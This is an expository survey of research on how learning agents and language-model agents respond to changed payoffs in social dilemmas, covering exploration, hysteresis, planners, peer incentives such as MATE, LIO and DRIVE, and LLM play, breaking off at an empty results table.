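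The agents had no memory of past rounds. They used α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and both started with the same Q-table. Banchio and Mantegazza ran at least 100 separate simulations of 100,000 rounds each, keeping g fixed within each simulation. When g was close to 1, the agents learned to defect. When g was close to 2, they mostly cooperated, even though defecting still earned a higher reward whatever the partner did.

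To explain this, Banchio and Mantegazza approximated the learning process with differential equations. Mutual defection is stable for every g. A cooperative steady state also exists if

g (1 − ε + ε²/2) ≥ 1

The term in brackets is the probability that two agents with the same preferred action take the same action in a given round. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.905, so cooperation has no steady state when g is below about 1.105. Above that value, both cooperation and defection are possible, and which one occurs depends on the starting tables and chance. As g falls towards the threshold, the two steady states move closer together, and random fluctuations can more easily push the agents into defection.

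In the cooperative state, the agents cycle between mutual cooperation and brief mutual defection. When g = 1.8, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3.6 and mutual defection gives each 2. While both agents prefer cooperation, each occasionally defects at random and earns 3.8. Over many such trials, the entry for defection overtakes the entry for cooperation in one agent's table, and this agent begins to defect. Its partner now earns 1.8 from cooperating instead of 3.6, so the partner soon defects too. Both then earn 2, and their entries for defection fall quickly. Their entries for cooperation barely change, because they now cooperate on only 5% of steps. Cooperation soon has the higher entry again, and the agents return to it almost together, each earning 3.6, which confirms the old estimate.

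These agents have no record of what the partner did, so they cannot retaliate, though an observer might take their short spells of mutual defection for punishment. Banchio and Mantegazza call the effect spontaneous coupling. Their equations imply that, with ε = 0.1, agents in the cooperative state prefer cooperation about 99% of the time at g = 1.8, 95% at g = 1.4, 86% at g = 1.2, and half the time at the threshold.

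The coupling depends on the agents updating only the value of the action they take. If each agent also knew what the other action would have earned, it could update both values in every round. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such agents learn to defect, provided all actions keep occurring with some probability. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra knowledge therefore removes cooperation and leaves both agents worse off. It would help the single learner from the opening example, however, which would need only 7 steps instead of 140 to find out that C's reward had risen to 5.

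The same pattern appears in a market where two firms choose between a price of 0.5 and a price of 2. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one, but a firm that undercuts alone earns 1.25. Firms that update only their value estimate for the price they charged can stay at the high price, while firms that update their estimates for both prices end at the low one.

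Larger groups can also keep cooperating when defecting brings a higher reward. In Mintz and Fu (2024), *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, five Q-learners without memory each decide whether to contribute 1 unit of reward. Each contribution gives every member k units. If k is 0.9, contributing always lowers an agent's own reward by 0.1. With high learning rates and low discount factors, the agents still contributed 85% of the time, averaged over 100 runs. When k was 1.1, which makes contributing the better choice, they reached a similar level over a wider range of learning rates.

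Mintz and Fu attribute the similarity to group size, since an agent's payoff depends mostly on what the others do. With k = 0.9, an agent earns 3.5 if all five contribute and nothing if nobody does. The agents chose actions with a softmax rule, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. Under the setting used, an agent contributes 85% of the time only if its estimated value for contributing is about 0.87 higher than for defecting, although contributing actually pays 0.1 less. The measurements come after only 500 rounds, so some of this cooperation may have been temporary.

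### Escaping mutual defection

Agents that begin in mutual defection have a harder time learning to cooperate than the agents in the cooperative cycles, which already value cooperation highly. If one agent cooperates at random, it earns the payoff S, which reinforces its low estimate of cooperation. Its partner earns T, which raises its estimate of defection. The agents see the benefit of cooperation only if both explore it in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds when ε = 0.1.

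Compte measured how often pairs of agents escape mutual defection when R = 2, T = 2.5, S = −0.5 and P = 1. These payoffs stayed fixed in every run. Both agents started with Q-values of 1 for defection and 0.95 for cooperation, expressed on the scale of a single round's payoff. The table gives the probability that a pair left mutual defection within 10,000 rounds.

| Learning rate | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.2 |
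|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learning rate matters so much because agents rarely try cooperation at the same time. With Compte's discount factor of 0.95, one round of mutual cooperation raises a Q-value for cooperation from 0.95 to only 0.96 when α is 0.1, but to 1.00, equal to the value for defection, when α is 0.5. A slow learner therefore needs several rounds of mutual cooperation close together, before attempts to cooperate alone lower its estimate again.

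Pairs that left defection did not settle into lasting cooperation. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, they averaged 1.16 per round, which in this game means they cooperated about 16% of the time. In the best setting Compte tested, the average was 1.18. While table values lie between 1 and 2, matching actions raise the value of cooperation relative to defection for both agents, and mismatched actions lower it for both, so the agents return to matching actions after a mismatch. But if the mismatches last too long, the values drop below 1 and the pair returns to defection.

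Compte also let agents cooperate when their Q-value for cooperating was slightly below their Q-value for defecting. When one agent in a pair tolerated a gap of 0.04, its average payoff rose from 1.16 to 1.45, and that of its partner, which had no such tolerance, rose to 1.56. The game's rewards had not changed, so a small difference in how agents turn values into choices can make two societies respond very differently to the same incentives.

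Compte differs with Banchio and Mantegazza on whether two defecting agents can escape mutual defection. Compte points out that the continuous-time equations let agents react to each move instantly, so two agents can never explore at once and a defecting pair stays trapped. In simulations with discrete rounds, a pair can escape, but the chance is so small for slow learners that the equations are a good approximation.

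### Two learners that remember one round

Agents that remember only the previous round can learn rules that restore cooperation after a mistake. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer keep the learning and exploration rates constant, so the agents continually move between several pairs of rules instead of settling on one. The researchers ask how much time the agents spend in cooperative pairs.

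Three rules can each form an equilibrium when both agents use them: constant defection, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. In this setting, grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single random defection ends cooperation until both agents happen to explore at the same time. Under win-stay, lose-shift, if one agent defects at random, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again, so it is the only one of the three rules that keeps agents cooperating despite exploration.

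Agents leave an equilibrium when random rewards reverse the order of two entries in some state. Meylahn and Schäfer assume that this happens most easily where the gap between the entries is smallest, and they compare the smallest gap under each rule. Without exploration the calculation is short. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent that cooperates after mutual cooperation earns R now and R in the next round. If it defects, it earns T now and P in the next round, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating is better by γ(R − P) − (T − R). Under constant defection, cooperating once costs the agent P − S and changes nothing afterwards. Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap if γ exceeds

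γ_c = [ (T − R) + (P − S) ] / (R − P)

Greed makes win-stay, lose-shift easier to abandon, and fear makes constant defection harder to abandon, so both raise the boundary. With exploration, it becomes

γ_c = 2 [ (T − R) + (P − S) ] / { (1 − ε) [ 2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S) ] }

The next table gives this boundary for T = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0. The formula predicts that agents follow cooperative rules more than half the time when their discount factor is above the value shown.

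| Exploration rate | R = 0.7 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | None below 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Lowering R has a strong effect because it both increases greed and reduces R − P, the benefit of returning to cooperation. Agents with γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1 should mostly use cooperative rules when R is 0.8 and mostly defect when it is 0.7. More exploration also favours defection, since random moves make the benefit of future cooperation less certain.

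This condition is stricter than the one for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable at all. In Geng and colleagues' game, γ must exceed twice their stability threshold, even with almost no exploration. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, that raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1. Agents with γ = 0.8 could sustain win-stay, lose-shift for a while, but Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicts that they would spend most of their time defecting.

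Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters. They ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds for each combination, starting from different tables and keeping the payoffs fixed during each simulation. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for every pair of learning and exploration rates.

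It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. One reason is that even two agents using win-stay, lose-shift regularly pass through a round of mutual defection because of exploration. Another is that near the boundary, one agent often cooperates while the other defects. Widespread defection therefore ends at the boundary, but full cooperation may not follow.

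The evidence here comes more from the simulations than from the theory. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that agents keep returning to certain pairs of rules if the learning rate is low enough. But even in the most favourable case with γ = 0.55, the proof requires a learning rate below about 0.0003, while the main simulations used rates of 0.1 to 0.2. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the time spent under each rule settles to the same proportions from any starting point.

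That conjecture matters when incentives change during a run, because the agents then begin learning the new payoffs from unusual starting tables. In the main simulations, the ten starting tables generally led to nearly the same proportions, so agents whose payoffs change mid-run should eventually behave like agents trained from scratch under the new payoffs, though perhaps only after many millions of rounds. With lower learning and exploration rates, differences between starting tables could persist even after 200 million rounds, so separate runs may be a poorer guide for these slower learners.

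Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had earlier looked for a similar boundary in separate runs. His agents had one round of memory and constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. He calculated how strongly the payoffs would pull a population towards cooperation and towards defection if its members chose between grim trigger and constant defection. Cooperative rules began to appear when the ratio of the two pulls reached a critical value proportional to ε and to γ/(1 − γ). Schaefer used the simulations to estimate the part of this formula that depends on the learning rate, so its fit is weaker evidence than the fit of a boundary derived in advance.

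In Schaefer's simulations, cooperation rose sharply near the boundary where the payoffs and discount factor made grim trigger comfortably worthwhile. A small incentive change that crossed this boundary could change behaviour greatly, while a much larger one that didn't cross it might have little effect.

Exploration therefore helps a single learner discover that a neglected action has improved, and it gives pairs stuck in mutual defection a chance to escape it. But in the models of Banchio and Mantegazza, Meylahn and Schäfer, and Schaefer, more exploration makes cooperation harder to sustain. A designer who increases exploration to help agents respond to a new bonus may also have to offer a larger bonus.

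In all of these simulations, the rules that set the payoffs stayed fixed within each run. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (Huang, Cao and Wang, 2020) instead models groups whose payoffs shift during a run as the environment moves between states, partly in response to the agents' actions. The agents use actor-critic learning, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Compared with two rules that involve no learning, actor-critic learning increased cooperation in weak dilemmas and reduced it in strong ones. Because the agents observe the environment's current state, they can learn a response for each set of payoffs and reuse it when those payoffs return. A Q-learner that cannot observe the change has to overwrite its old entries each time.

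## What happens when an incentive is withdrawn or the rewards are rescaled?

Agents may not return to their earlier behaviour when a designer withdraws an incentive, even though the payoffs are back to their earlier values. This dependence of present behaviour on past incentives is called hysteresis. It can last only if the game has more than one stable outcome under the same payoffs, so that a temporary change can move agents from one outcome to another and leave them there. Agents that are merely slow to relearn can show the same pattern for a while.

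### A temporary change with a lasting effect

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) describes a game in which two players each choose A or B and earn nothing unless their choices match. If both choose A, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 4. This is a coordination game rather than a social dilemma. The players disagree about which match is better, but once they match, neither gains by switching alone.

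The players are Q-learners without memory or discounting, and they choose actions with a softmax rule:

P(A) = e^(Q(A)/τ) / [ e^(Q(A)/τ) + e^(Q(B)/τ) ]

The temperature τ controls exploration. When τ is close to 0, the player almost always takes the action with the higher entry, and when it is very high, the player chooses almost at random.

Player 1 starts with a temperature of 1 and player 2 with a temperature of 2, and they mostly match on B. The designer raises player 1's temperature to 5, lets play settle, and then restores the temperature to 1, keeping player 2's at 2 throughout. The table shows the settled behaviour at each stage and the resulting average payoffs.

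| Stage | Player 1's temperature | Player 1 chooses A | Player 2 chooses A | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5% | 14% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Raised exploration | 5 | 57% | 43% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Restored exploration | 1 | 99.7% | 73% | 7.3 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows have the same payoffs and the same temperatures, but the players have moved from B to A.

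Player 1 earns more from A whenever player 2 chooses A more than a third of the time. At the start, player 2 chooses A only 14% of the time, so player 1 stays with B. Raising player 1's temperature makes its choices more random, and player 2 adjusts. If player 1 chose evenly between the two actions, player 2 would choose A about 38% of the time, which is above a third, so A becomes the better action for player 1. As player 1's choices become less random again, it chooses A more and more often, and player 2 does too.

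Yang and colleagues present this as an easy way for a designer to improve a society, because a temporary intervention raises total payoffs permanently. The total rises from about 7.5 to 8.7, but player 2 loses more than half its income. Repeating the intervention would not restore B, because play would return to A each time. To do that, the designer would first have to lower player 2's temperature below about 1.44. Player 2 would then choose A less than a third of the time when player 1 plays at random, so player 1 would go back to B.

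These results come from differential equations that describe average learning and leave out the randomness of individual rounds. Simulated agents that learn from noisy rewards can jump between stable outcomes by chance, as Meylahn and Schäfer's Q-learners did, so for them hysteresis may be a long delay rather than a permanent effect.

### Why rescaling payoffs acts like changing exploration

The designer in this example changed exploration and left the payoffs alone, but for softmax learners the two are closely related. The softmax rule implies that the odds of choosing A over B are

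P(A) / P(B) = e^([Q(A) − Q(B)] / τ)

Without discounting, each entry settles at the average reward for its action. If the designer multiplies all of a player's payoffs by c, both entries eventually grow by a factor of c, and so does the gap between them. The odds become

P(A) / P(B) = e^(c [Q(A) − Q(B)] / τ) = e^([Q(A) − Q(B)] / (τ/c))

For a softmax learner, multiplying every payoff by c has the same effect on settled behaviour as dividing the temperature by c. Adding a constant to every payoff has no effect, because the differences between payoffs stay the same. Neither change matters in standard game theory, but a softmax learner explores more when those differences are smaller.

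A flat tax of 80% leaves a player with a fifth of its payoffs, so c is 0.2 and a temperature of 1 acts like a temperature of 5. When Yang and colleagues restate their example as taxes, player 2 pays 50% throughout, while player 1 pays 80% for a while and then nothing. Once its tax is removed, player 1 has the same payoffs as before the tax, but it now plays A.

Whether the effects of a temporary tax are reversible depends on its size. According to the equations, the stable outcome near B disappears when player 1's temperature exceeds about 1.5, equivalent to a tax of roughly 34%. A temporary tax of 20% would raise player 1's use of A from 5% to about 11%, and play would return to its old level once the tax ended. A researcher who tested only the smaller tax would conclude that the effects of taxation are reversible.

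An ε-greedy learner responds differently, because it considers only which entry is higher. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves its settled preference unchanged, but an unannounced cut can still disturb it for a time. Suppose both rewards are cut to a fifth for the single learner whose entries were 4 for D and 3 for C. The entry for D falls first, because the learner is using D, and after four trials it is below the outdated 3 for C. The learner then switches to C until it finds that C's reward has fallen too. Increasing the payoffs raises the entry for the usual action first, which makes the learner less likely to leave it. In a game with several stable outcomes, cutting the rewards could therefore dislodge agents from one of them when raising the rewards would not.

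### When a planner stops intervening

In 2018, Baumann and colleagues tested the withdrawal of incentives in three social dilemmas. Each dilemma had two learners, and each learner cooperated with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), where θ was the only number it could adjust. The learners adjusted θ by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. They had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not retaliate or reciprocate. Both started with a 25% chance of cooperating.

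A planning agent observed the learners' actions and could add up to 3 to each learner's reward, or subtract up to 3 from it, to raise their total payoff from the original game. The added rewards could raise that total only by changing what the learners did later, so at each step the planner calculated how an added reward would alter their next update. After 4,000 one-round episodes, Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the same learners play another 4,000. They ran each game ten times, and every game had R = 3 and P = 1. The percentages are average probabilities of mutual cooperation.

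| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | 4 and 0 | 3.5 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Greed and fear | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and −1 | −1 and 1 |
| Separate runs that never had a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 episodes with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more episodes without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it mostly punished defection instead, which by then took less intervention. The amount it needed to add fell towards zero. By the time Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off, the cooperating learners were receiving almost nothing from it, so they lost a threat of punishment rather than a regular payment.

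Without that threat, each learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%, although some one-sided cooperation remained. The learners' total payoff averaged 2.60, compared with 2 for complete defection, so their probabilities of cooperating still added up to about 0.3. Q-learners that remember one previous round could in principle sustain cooperation through reciprocity, but Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts that they would also defect most of the time, because the boundary it gives for these payoffs is a discount factor of 1.

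In Chicken, greed remains but fear is negative. A learner gains by defecting only if its partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Once one learner begins to defect regularly, the other does better if it keeps cooperating. The reported total payoff of 5.73 confirms this pattern, since it implies that the learners defected together in only about 1% of rounds and that one defected alone in about 45%.

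Cooperation in Chicken was probably still falling when the 53.8% was measured. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 29.4 percentage points, and mutual cooperation is not stable in this game. The incentive to defect from mutual cooperation is half as strong as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because greed is 0.5 instead of 1. With more episodes, the learners would probably approach the 3.7% seen in runs that never had a planner.

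The Stag Hunt result is true hysteresis. Greed is negative, so neither learner gains by leaving mutual cooperation, and a learner does better by cooperating whenever its partner cooperates more than half the time. Learners that started at 25% cooperation were below this level and ended in defection. The planner's learners were at about 99% cooperation when the planner stopped, so they kept cooperating. The same payoffs produced 0.004% mutual cooperation in the first group and 99.6% in the second.

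These results depend on the planner using the exact expected payoffs, as it did in the main runs. When it estimated them from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though it still reached 96.0% in the Stag Hunt. The average added reward per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma also rose from 0.77 to 3.31. Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could only transfer rewards between the learners. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation then averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 45.3 points, about what seven successful runs and three failures would give. Such a planner cannot make mutual defection less attractive, because both defectors earn the same and any transfer between them leaves their total unchanged.

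### Withdrawing a bonus while a tax remains

A designer may also withdraw one incentive and keep another. *Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021) models a citizen who chooses between supplying good and bad data, and a company that chooses whether to pay for and protect the data. The payoffs are R = 5, T = 6, S = 0 and P = 1, so greed and fear are both 1. Both players are policy-gradient learners without memory.

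A third learner, the regulator, taxes both players at the same rate, up to 50%, and divides the proceeds equally between them. The tax changes nothing when both players earn the same. At a tax rate of x, a player who defects alone ends with 6 − 3x and the cooperator with 3x. Greed and fear are both 1 − 3x, so a rate above one third removes the dilemma without the regulator adding any reward of its own.

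For the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, the regulator also paid both players a bonus whenever they both cooperated. It then stopped the bonus but kept the tax. The players continued to cooperate, and their average payoff stayed high. In runs with only the tax, the average payoff moved towards 3, well below the 5 of mutual cooperation. The temporary bonus seems to have had a lasting effect. But the regulator kept adjusting its tax rate in both sets of runs, so the rates may have differed too. If the rate was above one third when the bonus ended, the players were no longer in a dilemma and had no reason to defect.

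Gallego and colleagues repeated the experiment without the tax, and the players failed to cooperate even with high bonuses. They conclude that the tax is necessary both for learning to cooperate and for continuing to do so. The runs support the first conclusion better than the second, because players who never learned to cooperate can't show whether cooperation would survive the tax's withdrawal. The players failed to learn because a bonus paid only for mutual cooperation reduces greed but leaves fear at 1. With a bonus of 2, for example, the game is a Stag Hunt in which cooperating gives a higher payoff only if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

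### Rewards that agents give each other

Agents can also reward or penalise one another without an outside planner or regulator, which is called peer incentivization. An incentive that is large enough for one set of payoffs may be too small for another. Altmann and colleagues compare three earlier methods with a new one designed to avoid this problem.

The simplest is Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange, or MATE, in which agents exchange tokens that each add a fixed amount x to a reward or subtract it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators each receive 2x on top of R. When only one agent defects, the cooperator receives x and the defector loses x. Two defectors receive nothing. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. Together these conditions require

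x ≥ max { (T − R)/3, P − S }

Altmann and colleagues use R = −1, T = 0, S = −3 and P = −2. Greed and fear are both 1, so a token of 1 is just large enough. The table shows what happens when the designer multiplies the payoffs by 10.

| Game with tokens | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Cooperate alone | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, token of 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
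| Payoffs × 10, token of 1 | −8 | −1 | −29 | −20 | 7 | 9 |
| Payoffs × 10, token of 10 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, cooperating is better by 2 against a cooperator and equally good against a defector. After the increase, defecting is better by 7 against a cooperator and by 9 against a defector. The underlying game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the token is now too small to offset the gain from defecting. A designer who knew about the change could restore cooperation by raising the token to 10.

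A learned incentive may not follow such changes by itself. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called LIO, in which each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate function that decides how much to reward the others for their actions. The paper illustrates the difficulty of learning to give such rewards with a game in which one agent must pull a lever, which gives it a reward of −1, before another can leave through a door and receive 10. The second agent would gain by rewarding the first for pulling the lever. But this reward changes the first agent's behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, so an agent that learns from the rewards of the current episode sees little benefit from giving it.

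LIO addresses this by having each giver account for how its payments change what the recipients learn. The agents play an episode, the recipients update their policies using the payments they received, and the agents play again with the new policies. Each giver works out how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update and, through it, the giver's own rewards in the second episode. It then adjusts its payments to increase those rewards, with a penalty for large payments. Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they can calculate these effects exactly.

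The version of LIO that Altmann and colleagues tested could not fully adapt to larger payoffs because they capped its payments at the largest penalty in the original game, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once the payoffs more than triple, greed and fear both exceed 3, and no payment within the cap can make cooperating the better choice in a single round. LIO's failures under large payoffs are therefore partly a result of the cap and do not show that learned incentives in general depend on the original scale.

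Inequity aversion, the third of the earlier methods, makes agents dislike unequal rewards. It leaves equal outcomes alone. When one agent defects, it changes the payoffs of the two agents to

Exploited cooperator: S − α(T − S)

Defector: T − β(T − S)

Here α is the weight inequity aversion puts on earning less than the other agent, and β is the weight on earning more. Altmann and colleagues used values suggested by the method's inventors, α = 5 and β = 0.05. When one agent cooperates and the other defects in their Prisoner's Dilemma, these weights lower the cooperator's payoff from −3 to −18 but the defector's only from 0 to −0.15. Fear rises from 1 to 16 and greed falls only to 0.85, so the method makes cooperation less attractive overall. To remove greed, β would have to exceed (T − R)/(T − S), which is one third here. Multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not change that threshold,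 so with these weights inequity aversion fails in this game at every scale.

### How DRIVE sets incentives from reward differences

Altmann and colleagues propose a method called DRIVE, short for Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange. It has no token or weight for a designer to set. Instead, agents compare rewards and use the differences as incentives. After each joint action:

1. Each agent checks whether its result was at least as good as it expected. It adds its reward to its discounted estimate of future rewards and subtracts its previous estimate. If the result is zero or more, it sends its reward to its neighbours.
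2. Each neighbour that receives a reward subtracts it from its own average reward in the current epoch, which is a batch of ten episodes, and sends the difference back.
3. The agent that sent its reward adds the lowest difference it receives to that reward.
4. A neighbour that replied subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward.

Both agents then learn from the adjusted rewards.

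If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above defects against a partner that cooperates, the defector earns 0 and the cooperator earns −3. The defector did better than it expected, so it reports its reward of 0. If the cooperator has been exploited throughout the epoch, its average reward is −3 and it replies with −3. The defector's adjusted reward is then 0 − 3 = −3 and the cooperator's is −3 + 3 = 0, so the exchange has swapped T and S. Cooperating now earns 2 more than defecting, whatever the partner does, and 20 more if the designer multiplies the payoffs by 10.

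The swap is complete only if the partner is exploited persistently. If the two agents have cooperated for almost the whole epoch, the partner's average reward is close to −1. An agent that then defects once and reports 0 receives a reply of about −1 and ends with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated. The exchange therefore removes the gain from an isolated defection but adds almost no penalty. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does, but the proof assumes that the cooperator's average equals S. They also state that the result concerns incentives and does not guarantee that learning will converge.

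### The rescaling experiments

Altmann and colleagues tested the methods in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Harvest with 12 agents, and in Coin with two or four agents. Each agent in Coin has a colour and earns 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin matches another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Agents therefore cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. The researchers ran each method 20 times in each game, for 4,000 epochs per run.

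With constant rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. Both reached the highest levels of cooperation in Coin, and in Harvest MATE did slightly better. The differences appeared when the rewards changed during training under the four schedules described earlier. If m is the epoch, the schedules multiply rewards by these amounts:

| Schedule | Multiplier | Range over 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
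| Steady growth | 1 + 0.001m | 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | e^(−0.001m) | 1 to 0.02 |
| Steps | 10, plus 1 every 1,000 epochs | 10 to 14 |
| Oscillation (plus a constant 0.001) | (1 − m/4000) cos²(0.002m) | 1 to 0, with three near-zero points |

The first three schedules had little effect on DRIVE's learning curves. Under the fourth, cooperation occasionally dipped when the multiplier came close to zero, then recovered quickly. According to the formula, the multiplier is close to zero near epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927. All actions then yield almost the same reward, so the dilemma briefly disappears. Altmann and colleagues report these results as curves and descriptions, without a table of final scores, so the differences are hard to quantify precisely.

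The other methods did less well. LIO stayed cooperative under all four schedules in four-player Coin but became less cooperative in the other games. MATE stayed cooperative only under steady growth in Harvest. In all other cases its cooperation fell substantially, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives. Inequity aversion never did better than those agents in Coin.

MATE failed when payoffs grew because its token was too small, but it also failed when payoffs decayed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a token of 1 is more than large enough when payoffs shrink, so the condition for cooperation still holds. The tokens may have become so large compared with the game's own rewards that agents learned mainly from them, but the experiments do not test this.

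The step schedule starts with the larger rewards, so for a method with a token of 1 it is close to a separate run. It therefore provides little evidence about how established cooperation responds to a change.

### Invariance is not adaptation

The four schedules only rescale or shift the rewards, so a Prisoner's Dilemma never becomes Chicken or a Stag Hunt. Altmann and colleagues exclude changes that could alter the game itself, such as clipping large rewards or altering only some states.

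Plain policy-gradient agents in these experiments do not notice the schedules at all, because they normalise their returns. In each epoch an agent subtracts the mean μ of its returns G and divides by their standard deviation σ. If rescaling turns each return G into cG + B, then

[ (cG + B) − (cμ + B) ] / (cσ) = (G − μ) / σ

With normalisation, the agent makes the same update when the rewards are multiplied by c. Without it, each update would be c times as large before any adjustment by the optimiser. The schedules therefore do not make the games harder for an ordinary learner, but they do interfere with methods that add incentives of a fixed size. DRIVE avoids this problem because its incentives scale with the rewards.

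DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully. A defector that never sends its reward to its neighbours receives no penalty. In the two-player example, it keeps its 0 and leaves its partner with −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gives up the benefits of exchange and gains no stable advantage, but they also list its payoff as T, the highest in the game. A neighbour can also profit by understating its average. If it does so by 1 and both agents apply the false difference, its adjusted reward rises by 1 and the other agent's falls by 1.

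With more agents, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector reports its reward. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on agents' own reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends a request. Every simulated agent followed the protocol automatically, so the experiments do not show whether agents would learn to evade it. A designer who trains all the agents can build the protocol into them. If the agents belong to competing owners, the designer would need some way to verify their reports.

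The type of game never changed in the experiments, so they do not show whether DRIVE agents would adapt to a new dilemma. The swap of T and S suggests the agents might not respond even when they should. After a complete swap, cooperating is the better action whenever R exceeds S and T exceeds P, even if mutual cooperation has become worse than mutual defection (R below P). Suppose cooperation becomes less productive in the game with R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1, and R falls to 0.5. Two agents would now earn 1 each by defecting, but the swapped payoffs would still lead them to cooperate and earn 0.5 each.

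## Do language-model agents respond to the payoffs they are told about?

A language-model agent can respond to a new payoff on its first move, because the payoff is in its prompt and training has already taught it something about comparing numbers and about games. The Q-learner in the earlier example needed about 140 steps of trial and error to discover that a neglected action's payoff had risen from 3 to 5.

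A language model's training text includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and these usually conclude that a rational player defects in a single round and that tit-for-tat does well over many. A model may recognise the game and repeat that conclusion without working anything out from the payoffs in its prompt. With ordinary payoffs, recalling the conclusion and reasoning from the payoffs can lead to the same move. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong, or change them in a way that should make no difference to the choice.

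All the experiments below compare separate runs.

### Different games, different play

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models several single-round games. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, and the researchers collected ten answers per condition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, eight of nine models defected essentially every time. The ninth, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

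Five of the models also played the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, they cooperated at high rates. In this version of Chicken, two drivers each get 0 if both swerve and −10 if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. The models mostly chose to swerve with a probability of 90%, which is the equilibrium for these payoffs. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, swerving yields −q on average and going straight yields 1 − 11q. These are equal when q is 0.1.

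So the same models can defect, cooperate or mix in the right proportion, depending on the payoffs in the prompt. But all three games are standard, so the models could have reproduced answers from their training data.

### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues multiplied every penalty in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000, a change that should have no effect. Before scaling, the two suspects receive penalties of 2 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. A lone defector receives 0 and a lone cooperator 10. With penalties counted as negative payoffs, greed is 2 and fear is 4.

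Rescaling the penalties doesn't change any best reply, so an agent that only wants to minimise its expected penalty should make the same choices at every scale. Game theory also predicts that this agent will defect in every round, because the prompt announces the number of rounds. Nothing follows the tenth round, so a self-interested agent defects in it. Cooperating in the ninth round then can't earn any later cooperation, so the agent defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

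Han and colleagues ran five models, each against itself, in August and September 2026. Three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are small, cheap models in their families. Each model played 200 games at each scale, spread over five languages. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves at seven of the ten scales. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten, in percentage points.

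| Model | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 0.25 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
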